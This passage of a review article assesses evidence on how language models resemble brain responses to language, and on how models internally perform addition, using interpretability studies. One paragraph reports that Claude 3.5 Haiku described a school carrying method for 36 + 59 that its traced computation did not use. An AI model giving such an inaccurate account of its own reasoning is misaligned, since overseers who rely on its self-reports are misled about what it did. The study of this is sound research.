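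If the fit barely varies across layers, there is little variation for either property to explain. The setup may be the reason it varies so little. Yang and colleagues gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, which limits what its deeper layers can add. They also averaged the brain signal over 416 large regions and used a different method to estimate dimension. The fit varied more across layers when they tried Mistral, a much larger model that predicts the next word.

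Yang and colleagues favor a simpler explanation, that much of the fit comes from information about word meanings that remains in every layer. BERT's contextual embeddings didn't consistently score higher than static ones, which supports this explanation. The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound, although the model received only text. Features such as the rate of speech probably contributed to those scores, and these features would also be available from any layer.

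### The language of the training text

In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used the same recordings to test more directly what training contributes. They compared two models with the same architecture and 7 billion parameters each. About 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's training text was English, while an estimated 55% of Baichuan2-7B's was Chinese. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured responses, with whole scanner runs held out. It also includes XLM-R Large, a model trained on many languages.

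| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.213 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.131 |
| XLM-R Large | 0.208 | 0.191 | 0.197 |

LLaMA fitted the English listeners best, and Baichuan fitted the Chinese listeners best. (Baichuan's lowest score was for French, although the paper's abstract says English.) Each language group was scanned at a different site, so comparing scores between groups is risky. But scanner differences can't explain why LLaMA scored higher than Baichuan for English and lower for Chinese, because both models predicted the same brain recordings within each group.

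This is good evidence that the fit depends on what a model has learned, and that architecture and size aren't enough. The XLM-R results are further evidence about size, because XLM-R has less than a tenth as many parameters as LLaMA but did almost as well on English and much better on Chinese.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the learning matters, because a model trained on little Chinese text will have poor representations of both Chinese words and Chinese grammar. LLaMA and Baichuan are also only roughly matched, because their developers used different tokenizers and text of different quality.

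Guo and colleagues found that models tended to fit brain responses better in languages whose text they predicted better, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between prediction error and fit. This is compatible with the plateau AlKhamissi and colleagues found, because further improvement in prediction may add little to the fit once a model predicts a language well. LLaMA predicts English well and Chinese badly, so comparing the two is much like comparing a late checkpoint with a very early one.

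The paper's title dismisses typology, meaning structural differences between languages, more firmly than its results justify. Fit also declined with grammatical distance from a model's main language, even after Guo and colleagues controlled for each language's share of the training text. Because they studied only three languages, they rightly treat this as a pattern for larger studies to check.

### Damaging the fit on purpose

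All these comparisons involve models that differ in many ways at once. A more direct approach is to remove whatever predicts brain responses from a trained model and see what else the model loses. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did this with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, using fMRI recordings of people reading *Harry Potter* or stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

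Merlin and Toneva attached a small layer to predict the scans from the language model's last-layer activations. They reversed the error signal that would normally adjust the model to improve these predictions, so each adjustment made the activations less useful for predicting the scans. At the same time, they continued the model's ordinary language training on the story text to keep it good at predicting words. For comparison, they put other copies of the model through the same procedure with the scans in scrambled order, so that there was no real link between text and brain to remove.

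The researchers kept only the pairs of models in which brain fit had dropped significantly and word prediction hadn't. They then tested whether simple classifiers could extract linguistic information from the activations, using more than 200 datasets on topics such as syntax, meaning and reasoning. Overall, the models trained to have a poor brain fit did worse than the comparison models significantly more often than they did better. The averaged differences for separate areas, such as syntax, were not significant. The results for GPT-2 were weak. The overall difference just missed significance for *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent for the *Moth* stories, where the procedure had reduced the fit less.

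Merlin and Toneva's experiment supports the claim that some of the information that predicts the brain is also useful for linguistic tasks, which is narrower than their conclusion that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. To stop the model from predicting the scans, their procedure has to erase information about the text, perhaps including which words it contains and where each sentence begins. The comparison models used scrambled scans, which don't require erasing anything in particular, so those models may simply have been damaged less. A stricter comparison would remove something that is as easy to predict from the text as the scans are but unrelated to the brain.

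The researchers also trained models to fit the brain better. These models beat the comparison models in every setting, but they didn't always beat the original model, which had no extra training. Some of their advantage over the comparison models may therefore come from the harm that the reversed signal did to those models.

In the pairs that the researchers kept, the models predicted the story text about as well as before, even though a regression could extract less brain-relevant information from their last layer. This bears on the argument about objectives because it suggests that brain fit can decline to some extent without next-word prediction getting worse, as Antonello and Huth's account would allow. However, the test used little text, and finding no significant difference in prediction doesn't prove that there was none.

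In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed parts of six models, each with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. They estimated how important each parameter was for predicting text in English, Chinese and French, then set to zero the top 1% of the parameters that mattered in all three languages. The correlation between predicted and measured responses in the *Little Prince* recordings fell by 60% across the whole brain.

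This lesion also destroyed the models' ability to handle language. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Its vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so the damaged model did far worse than it would have by giving every token the same probability. Such a model would be unlikely to still fit the brain well. Cui and colleagues compared the lesions with the removal of random parameters and found that the losses in fit were greatest in language areas, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a general breakdown. They propose comparing models that are equally bad at language but have lost different parameters.

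A model that could no longer predict text still kept about 40% of its correlation with brain responses, about the same share that untrained models reached in Caucheteux and King's fMRI data. Simple features such as position could explain much of the remaining correlation.

Cui and colleagues' smaller lesions are more useful because they left the models mostly working. Removing parameters that mattered mainly for one language reduced the fit most for native listeners of that language. The English lesions affected the fit for French listeners more than for Chinese listeners, and the French lesions affected the fit for English listeners more than for Chinese listeners. Like the comparison between LLaMA and Baichuan, this suggests that a model's fit to speakers of a language depends on what it has learned about that language.

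### How much of an activation the fit involves

Even when training clearly improves the fit, the score may depend on only a small part of what the model represents. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured the size of that part using three kinds of brain recordings: ECoG from people listening to a podcast, signals from electrodes deep in the brains of people watching the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI from people listening to stories. They applied the same analysis to five trained language models and a GPT-2 with random weights.

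An ordinary encoding model can use a different weighted sum of the activation for every recording site. Paris and Finn used reduced-rank regression, which makes all the sites share a limited number of weighted sums, k. It splits the table of weights W into two parts,

W = AB

where A reduces the activation to k numbers and B uses those k numbers to predict the response at each site. If k is 1, every site must get its prediction from the same single number. The researchers raised k step by step until the predictions of new data stopped improving.

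Regressions using only 1% to 3% of the activation's dimensions matched the full regression. For GPT2-XL, whose activations have 1,600 dimensions, that would be 16 to 48. In the podcast data, the average over models and layers was 20 dimensions. The small regressions often did slightly better than the full ones, presumably because they had fewer dimensions with which to fit noise.

The directions that predicted the brain differed from those along which the activations varied most. When Paris and Finn used principal components instead, they generally needed hundreds of dimensions to predict it as well. This casts doubt on Hong and colleagues' check on model size, because their 50 principal components probably left out much of the useful information.

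The useful directions were partly the same across participants. For a new participant, directions chosen only from other participants' recordings usually worked about as well as directions chosen with the new participant's data included. Directions chosen on one dataset worked less well on another, partly because the texts were different.

Claims that a model "processes language like the brain" usually rest on a score for the whole activation. Paris and Finn's result means that a regression could leave out at least 97% of the dimensions in these datasets and score just as well. Two models could therefore score equally well by sharing the few directions that matter for the score, even if they differed in everything else they represent. We can't tell from the score whether the rest of the model resembles anything in a person. The untrained GPT-2 gave a similar result, so a small shared space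 is not in itself a sign that a model has learned language.

Some of the information in that small space is quite simple. In all three datasets, sentence position and uncertainty about the next word were easier to read from the directions that predicted brain responses than from the same number of principal components. The loudness of the speech was also easier to read, although the models had received only a transcript and can't have represented the sound itself. The regression must have selected text features that happen to vary with loudness, and it did so because the listeners' brains were responding to a voice.

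Paris and Finn give two possible reasons why the space is so small. Brain recordings are coarse and noisy, so they may reveal only a few dozen dimensions. Or the recordings may contain more information about language that the models don't represent. If noise is the limit, other parts of the activation could have counterparts in the brain that better recordings would detect. A small space isn't necessarily trivial, since twenty numbers can distinguish a great many sentences.

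## Experiments with sentences designed for the test

In a story, the words and sentence structure nearly always change together. "The dog bit the man" might be followed by "the doctor cleaned the wound", and a regression can distinguish the two by vocabulary alone. A test of structure needs pairs like "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", and hardly any story contains both. Dolan (2026) explains in *Human brains track who did what to whom in ways AI language models don't* that a model can match brain responses to natural stories just by identifying words and the intended senses of ambiguous ones.

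The advantage of contextual over static embeddings doesn't settle the matter, because nearby words can show which sense of "bank" is meant whatever their order. Researchers have therefore used sentences that they altered, wrote or selected for the purpose.

### Scrambling the model's input

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, reused the passage recordings from the 2021 benchmark. They fitted a regression to predict brain responses from GPT2-XL's activations for the original sentences. Then they gave GPT2-XL altered versions of the test sentences and measured how well the same regression predicted the responses to the originals. If removing some part of the sentences does not make the predictions worse, the regression did not depend on that part.

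| What GPT2-XL received | Correlation | Loss of fit |
|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 | |
| One word swapped with its neighbor | 0.32 | 8% |
| All the words in reverse order | 0.27 | 24% |
| Only the content words | 0.28 | 20% |
| Only the nouns | 0.21 | 42% |
| Only the function words, such as "in" and "that" | 0.06 | 83% |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 | 13% |
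| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 | 68% |
| A random sentence | 0.01 | 98% |

Kauf and colleagues conclude that the similarity between model activations and brain responses comes mainly from the meanings of the content words and much less from word order or function words. Scrambled text might have lowered the score only because the regression had not been fitted on such text, so they also fitted it on altered sentences. The pattern across conditions stayed largely the same.

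However, they divided the data by sentence and not by passage. With shuffled splits like these, a regression can score well by identifying the passage a sentence came from. Content words make this possible, since "beekeeper" and "pollen" indicate a passage about beekeeping in any order, while "in every to that" could come from any passage. Identifying the passage would therefore produce much the same results as a real match in word meaning. It would also explain why another sentence from the same passage did about as well as a paraphrase, which shares far more words with the original and means nearly the same thing.

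Another flaw in that comparison is that about 54% of the "replaced" sentences were the originals, because often only one sentence from a passage was in the test set and there was no other to exchange it with. With two large test sets instead of five small ones, this share fell to 17% and the main pattern remained, but the splits still divided passages between the training and test sets.

The general conclusion probably still holds, because on contiguous splits of the same recordings, Feghhi and colleagues could account for most of GPT2-XL's fit with static word embeddings plus sentence length and position. But nobody can tell from the percentages in the table how much of each loss reflects language and how much reflects the passage being harder to guess.

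Even with better splits, scrambling would be a weak test of structure, because the words of most sentences allow only one sensible arrangement. Someone who reads "beekeeper", "conserve", "plants" and "pollen" in any order can tell that the beekeeper, not the plants, does the conserving.

### The same words in different roles

For *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote sentences whose meaning can't be determined from their words alone. They began with six sentences, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and made 18 versions of each. Some versions swap the roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Others substitute a noun or verb, or add details such as a time or place.

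The researchers recruited 39 English speakers and kept 30, after excluding people who moved too much or did badly on comprehension questions. Each participant read all 108 sentences, usually four times, in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than most fMRI studies use. The researchers compared brains and models by RSA, which doesn't use regression and so needs no separate training and test sets. The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs, and the most informative are the 918 pairs from the same group of 18, which share many of their words.

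The study compared four kinds of model. The simplest averages the static embeddings of a sentence's content words, so it represents "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" identically. A transformer can distinguish the two sentences, but its representations of them won't necessarily be far apart. A graph model represents each sentence as a network of concepts and counts the links that two sentences share. In "the dog bit the man", for example, the dog is linked to the biting as its agent.

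The fourth is a hybrid, which sorts the words into roles such as verb, agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted on), and compares two sentences role by role:

similarity = Σ wᵣ(0.5 + cosᵣ) / Σ wᵣ

Here cosᵣ is the cosine similarity of the words that fill role r, and wᵣ is that role's weight, which is 3 for the verb and 2 each for the agent and patient. A role missing from one sentence contributes zero.

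In this invented example, "man" and "boy" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and every other pair of different words has a similarity of 0.2. Dividing the hybrid's result by its maximum of 1.5 gives the following similarities.

| Compared with "the dog bit the man" | Averaged words | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| "The man bit the dog" | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "The dog bit the boy" | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The hybrid model and the averaged-words model rank the similarity of these sentences in opposite orders. Suppose brain responses to two sentences about a dog attacking are more alike than responses to one of those sentences and a version with the roles reversed. Over many such pairs, the hybrid's similarity scores will then correlate positively with the similarity of brain responses, and the averaged-words model's scores will correlate negatively.

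Fodor and colleagues found this. The table gives average rank correlations with responses in the language network across the 918 pairs, controlling for differences in sentence length. The last column compares the models with similarity ratings that 502 other people gave online.

| Model | Brain responses | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
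| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers did much better than averaged words, so they must represent some structure. They also did clearly worse than the hybrid, which seems to be mainly because they placed role-swapped sentences about as close together as sentences with a substituted word or an added detail. The researchers had publicly registered their prediction of this ranking, so they probably didn't find it by trying many analyses.

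Over all 5,778 sentence pairs, the correlations with brain responses for transformers and averaged words differed by only 0.001. Most of those pairs, like sentences in a story, share few words, and on such material a model that ignores word order matched brain responses about as well as a transformer did.

The transformer figure is the average of five correlations, for ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embeddings. Only DefSent's correlation was not negative. SentBERT and DefSent were also trained further to produce useful sentence vectors, so the average does not show the effect of pretraining alone. Fodor and colleagues separately tested each layer of Llama 3, a general-purpose language model. Two early layers had slightly positive correlations with the brain, and every layer from the fourth onward had a negative correlation.

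### What the reviewers questioned

*eLife* published the referees' comments alongside *When word order matters*, and they affect how far the study's results can be relied on. One referee pointed out that people's own ratings matched the brain recordings poorly. On the 918 pairs, the correlation was close to zero, below the hybrid's. The ratings were highly consistent, so unreliable raters can't be the reason. Fodor and colleagues reply that the raters were different people and compared pairs of sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time.

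People's own judgments also had a near-zero correlation with these scans, so such a correlation doesn't show that a representation is unlike a person's. The scans seem to capture some aspect of reading a sentence that is related to its structure but is far from the whole of its meaning. The transformers matched people's ratings almost as well as the hybrid did, and when the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method.

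Another referee worried that the sentences' appearance on the screen might have affected the results, since the graph model fitted the visual cortex best of all. The researchers therefore controlled for how similarly the visual cortex responded to each pair of sentences. The ranking of the four models held, and correlations fell far more for the transformers than for the graph and hybrid models. The referee still noted that the structural models' correlations shrank with this control.

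The results also depend on how a model measures similarity. The same graphs fitted brain responses poorly when a different algorithm compared them, and a second hybrid that extracted roles more crudely also fitted poorly. One hybrid, using role weights that the researchers had fixed in an earlier study, and one way of comparing graphs beat a transformer, but these results don't show that every model with explicit structure would.

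A referee asked for a separate analysis of the role-swapped pairs, which are central to the argument. The researchers declined because this would leave few pairs and remove the contrast between types of change. That is a reasonable defense of the main analysis, but without the separate analysis, the evidence that the swaps are responsible comes from inspecting scatterplots.

Much of the disagreement concerns what RSA can show. Fodor and colleagues agree with their referees that transformers encode who did what to whom. GPT-4 assigned the roles for their hybrid, so a transformer supplied the structure that fitted the brain best. They claim that swapping the roles moves a sentence less far in a transformer's vector space than in the brain. If information about roles occupies only a few dimensions, it will hardly affect the distances between sentences that RSA compares, though a regression could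 still detect it. Paris and Finn's regressions needed so few dimensions that a transformer could predict brain responses well and still arrange sentences quite differently from the brain overall.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied the same question without brain scans. They examined how four language models represent who did what to whom, and they too report a contrast between the models' representations and people's similarity judgments.

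The sentences in the *eLife* study were also unusually plain. Each had one clause in the active voice, contained no pronouns or names, and was not part of a longer text. The researchers reduced each brain response to a single pattern over three seconds, which can't show how a reader builds the sentence's structure word by word.

### Grammar as a rhythm

Frequency tagging is a technique for measuring how the brain tracks the structure of speech over time. Listeners hear syllables at a steady rate of four per second. Every two syllables form a phrase and every four form a sentence, so phrases arrive twice a second and sentences once a second. If brain activity rises and falls once a second, the brain must be tracking something that spans the whole sentence.

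In *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, An, Song and colleagues (2025) applied this technique to people and language models. They recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 26 native Chinese speakers, and gave similar material as text to six models, including GPT-2 and two generations each of Gemma and Llama. A model has no clock, so they treated the activation at each syllable as if it came a quarter of a second after the previous one. They then looked for rhythms in individual neurons of the MLP blocks.

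All six models had neurons with a sentence rhythm, a phrase rhythm or both, and recording sites in the brain showed the same patterns. In the models, layers with many sentence neurons also had many phrase neurons, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.99. In the brain, phrase rhythms were most common in the early auditory cortex and sentence rhythms in higher areas, and the two were not significantly correlated across regions. An and colleagues infer that the brain separates two levels of structure that models process together. But the test covered only 12 regions in each hemisphere, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

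The rhythms also have a simpler explanation. In a series of English sentences built like "small dogs chase cats", a neuron that responds to any verb will become active every fourth word, which gives a perfect sentence rhythm without any representation of a sentence. The researchers knew of this problem and compared each text with a version in which they had shuffled the words across positions. Shuffling destroys both the regular spacing of the verbs and the sentences themselves, so the comparison can't show which caused the rhythm.

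An and colleagues also report RSA correlations between models and the left hemisphere of 0.51 to 0.65, far above those in the *eLife* study. Each figure is the average of the 100 best matches between single neurons and single recording sites. A model has thousands of neurons in each layer, so many would match some site well by chance. Llama 3.1 scored lower than the older Llama 2 (0.51 against 0.65), while Gemma 2 scored higher than Gemma. An and colleagues attribute Llama 3.1's result to training on more code and synthetic text, but did not test this, and the two Llama models differ in other ways.

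### Choosing sentences that control the response

The experiments above all used sentences that people chose. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) instead used an encoding model to search for new sentences that should produce an especially strong or weak response in the language network. They then scanned new participants reading these sentences, which drove and suppressed the network's response as predicted.

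This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing recordings. The researchers made their prediction before collecting the data. The participants were new, so the result could not depend on the quirks of one person's brain. They had fitted the regression to responses to 1,000 unconnected sentences rather than passages, so the passage effects that inflated the 2021 scores could not have inflated this result.

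Searching for sentences with the highest predicted response is also a severe test of the regression. If the regression relies on a feature that only happened to accompany strong responses in the original sentences, the search will tend to select sentences with extreme values of that feature. In many of them the feature will no longer accompany a strong response, so the predictions should fail badly. Their success suggests that the regression had found something that affects the response, or something very closely tied to it.

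But the researchers controlled only the overall strength of the response, which a system could predict from how hard a sentence is to process, without any information about who did what to whom. They also manipulated only the sentences, not the model or the brain. The experiment therefore shows that certain sentences cause strong responses, but not whether the model and the listener process those sentences by similar steps.

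There is good evidence that a sentence's difficulty matters a great deal to how the brain responds to it. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used 7-tesla recordings of eight people who each heard 200 varied sentences three times. Its regressions included each sentence's average surprisal (how hard its words are to predict) as well as the model's activations. In voxels that earlier work had linked to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted the responses as well as the two together. Surprisal also did relatively well in the frontal parts of the language network, while responses in the temporal parts depended more on what the sentence was about.

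To find out which content in the activations predicted the brain responses, Lepori and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma 2, a small model with 2,304 numbers per activation. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. The most successful autoencoder had about 32,000 features, and the regression used an average of 18 per voxel. These few features predicted the responses about as well as the full activations.

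Many of the selected features had recognizable themes, such as public figures, scenery, emotions or failure. The scenery feature appeared in the regressions for 156 of the 160 voxels that earlier work had linked to abstract meaning. Its weight can be negative, so its selection doesn't mean that these voxels responded more to scenery. A group of voxels that nobody had interpreted before responded to content about people. This finding is much more informative than a score because it gives researchers a hypothesis to test with new sentences.

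Two of the commonly selected features just tracked the number of tokens in the sentence, so sentence length is a factor here too. None of the features that Lepori and colleagues describe in detail represents who did what to whom. Their method may have made such features hard to find, because it averages each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, which discards where the feature was active.

This autoencoder learns its features in order, from general ones that roughly reconstruct the activation to increasingly specific ones. The general features predicted the brain best. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign that the match involves the main content of the model's representations. Paris and Finn's result seems to conflict with this, because the directions that predicted their recordings were not those along which activations varied most. The two findings may be compatible, since a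 feature can be general without being one of the directions of greatest variation. The studies also used different material. Lepori and colleagues used separate sentences, while Paris and Finn used mostly continuous stories and a film.

Any general features that the brain shares with a language model may be ones that most language models have in common. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues tested this idea by selecting sentences according to how closely different models agree in representing them. If models and brains have converged on the same representations, a model should fit the brain better on sentences about which the models agree. An and colleagues cite this work as support for such convergence. But agreement among models is not independent evidence of a human-like representation, because the models learn from much the same text with much the same objective and could also share departures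 from human processing.

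## Algorithms found inside language models that differ from human methods

Brain recordings reveal little about the steps that a person or a model follows. Researchers can study a model's steps directly, because they can read every activation, change any of them and run the model again on the same text to see what happens. They have used this approach, called mechanistic interpretability, to work out how models perform a small number of tasks.

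Addition is among the most studied tasks because its answers are easy to check and there is a standard human method to compare with. Schools teach children to write one number above the other, add the columns from right to left and carry a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. Explanations of this method are common in the text that models learn from, so if models pick up human methods in pretraining, addition is a reasonable place to look for one.

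### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to add two numbers from 0 to 99 without writing out any steps. Llama got 98% of the 10,000 possible sums right, GPT-J about 80% and Pythia 77%.

In all three models, a simple formula describes much of the activation for a number a:

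activation ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a table of weights fitted to the activations. The first term grows steadily with the number, while each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so this circle gives the last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

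A model can then add by rotation. Each step on the dial of 10 is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. Each step on the dial of 100 is 3.6°, so the same sum gives 25.2° + 28.8° = 54°, the position of 15. That dial alone could identify any answer below 100, but 14 and 16 are only 3.6° from 15, so a slight error would give the wrong number. On the dial of 10 they are 36° away, and on the dial of 2 they are on the opposite side.

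To check that GPT-J uses the dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. They ran the model on a sum such as 7 + 8 and saved the activation for the 7. Then they ran it on another sum, such as 3 + 8, replaced the activation for the 3 with the saved one, and measured how much the model's raw score for "15" rose. They repeated this with two approximations of the saved activation, each built from 9 numbers instead of 4,096. One used the helix formula, and the other used the first 9 principal components. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer.

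| Task | Full activation | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| Subtracting 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Dividing by 5 and rounding down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

For addition, the helix kept 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain its success. For multiplication and division, the helix did worse than the principal components, which means that the activations also contain useful information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

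The researchers then followed the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the equals sign. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into the answer. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with values calculated from the dials, the model did about 75% as well as with the real inputs.

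The gap in this account is the rotation itself. A network could perform it with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where in GPT-J this happens. They found the dials for the two numbers and the dials for the sum, without the step between them. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic can get from one to the other in at least two ways, which researchers call the "Clock" and the "Pizza". The evidence that models represent numbers on dials is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of adding with them.

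In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding the missing step in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for any other sum, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it also represents the months on a circle of 12 and could have moved six places around it.

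The researchers demonstrated this by moving the relevant part of the activation from one task to the other. When they moved it from a sum into a question about months, the model named the month that matched the sum about as often as it normally gets such questions right. When they moved it from a question about months into a sum, the model output the plain sum from the months question in over 60% of cases. The model sometimes output 114 instead of 14, which the researchers counted as a success. The dials would explain this error, because 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them.

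In layer 18, where the model combines the two numbers, addition depends mainly on 28 neurons. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP block lowered it to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each dial, and the contributions within a group add up to an arrow that points to the answer. Two of the neurons deal only with whether a number is odd or even. Switching off those two moved probability from the right answer to the numbers immediately next to it.

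Feucht and colleagues studied one model and did not trace how it gets from 14 to February. The overall method is also not very different from a human one, since a person might well add 8 and 6 and then subtract 12.

### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of some of the same models, reached a different conclusion. It examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four basic operations, and argued that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each narrow down the answer, rather than with a single algorithm.

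When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, it combines the small effects of neurons that respond to different patterns. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Together, these neurons raise the score of 158 above those of other possible answers.

Nikankin and colleagues first found that the model's arithmetic relies on most of its MLP blocks and very few of its attention heads. When they replaced everything else with average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score for the correct answer rather than by how often the model gets the answer right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one recognizable pattern.

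Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other rules presumably made up for some of the loss. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen for each problem, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training tested.

These experiments show that the neurons matter, but their labels are less certain. The researchers chose the patterns by looking at the neurons' activity, and they counted a neuron as a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. The number of matching neurons also doesn't predict success, since problems the model got wrong had more of them, on average, than problems it got right.

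The dials and the rules are partly two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that is active for even answers follows a rule about even numbers, and it also responds to a position on the dial of 2. The two descriptions differ on how organized the neurons are as a whole. Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons support the more organized account, at least in one layer of one model, because neurons that would look like separate rules work together to produce a position on a dial.

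Neither account involves adding columns and carrying. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama receive small numbers such as 226 as single tokens rather than separate digits, so they have no columns to add. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which split numbers into digits might work differently.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, computes a single sum. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP blocks that uses 30 million features, many with a meaning people can recognize. They then mapped which features influence which others on the way to the answer.

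The map for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other calculates the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. In the school method, the tens digit depends on carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15. In the map, the tens digit comes from the rough estimate, and no separate carrying step appears.

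The best evidence for this account comes from text that contains no addition problem. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where the model was about to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the model has to add 36 and 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If they had misidentified what the feature does, the swap would have been unlikely to produce such a specific change in such a different context. However, Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how often the model uses it.

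When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the map for this longer prompt contained the same features as before, so Claude hadn't used the method it described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that rewarded correct answers.

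### Errors in longer sums

Some models do receive numbers one digit at a time, and could in principle add in columns. But they write the answer from left to right, so they need to know what to carry before they have written any of the columns to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B copes with this when adding three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

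Φ = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after it)/100 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. When the true value is close to a whole number, a small error in the model's estimate can change the carry. If the true value is 0.98 and the model's estimate is 1.03, it carries a 1 that it shouldn't, and the digit is too large by one. The model's errors did cluster near whole numbers.

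Much of the evidence about the activations comes from classifiers and two-dimensional maps of the final layer. These show that the information is present, but patching gives stronger evidence that the model uses it. The pattern of errors is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on interpreting activations, and a similar pattern appears in much larger models.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. They looked for two kinds of error. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if their digits were lined up in the wrong columns. In a "close carry" error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, these accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5.

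A child could make either mistake on paper, but the pattern of the models' errors looks less human. Someone who forgets to carry should do so about as often when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10, but the models' carrying errors were concentrated at the borderline for carrying. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer groups digits in threes. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models neither behave strictly like humans nor reliably combine simple steps.

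The methods also seem to vary between models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models nearly 17,000 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer still matched the correct digit in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and did not appear in the Llama and Gemma models. Wen and colleagues' account of carrying errors didn't fit the Qwen3.5-2B results.

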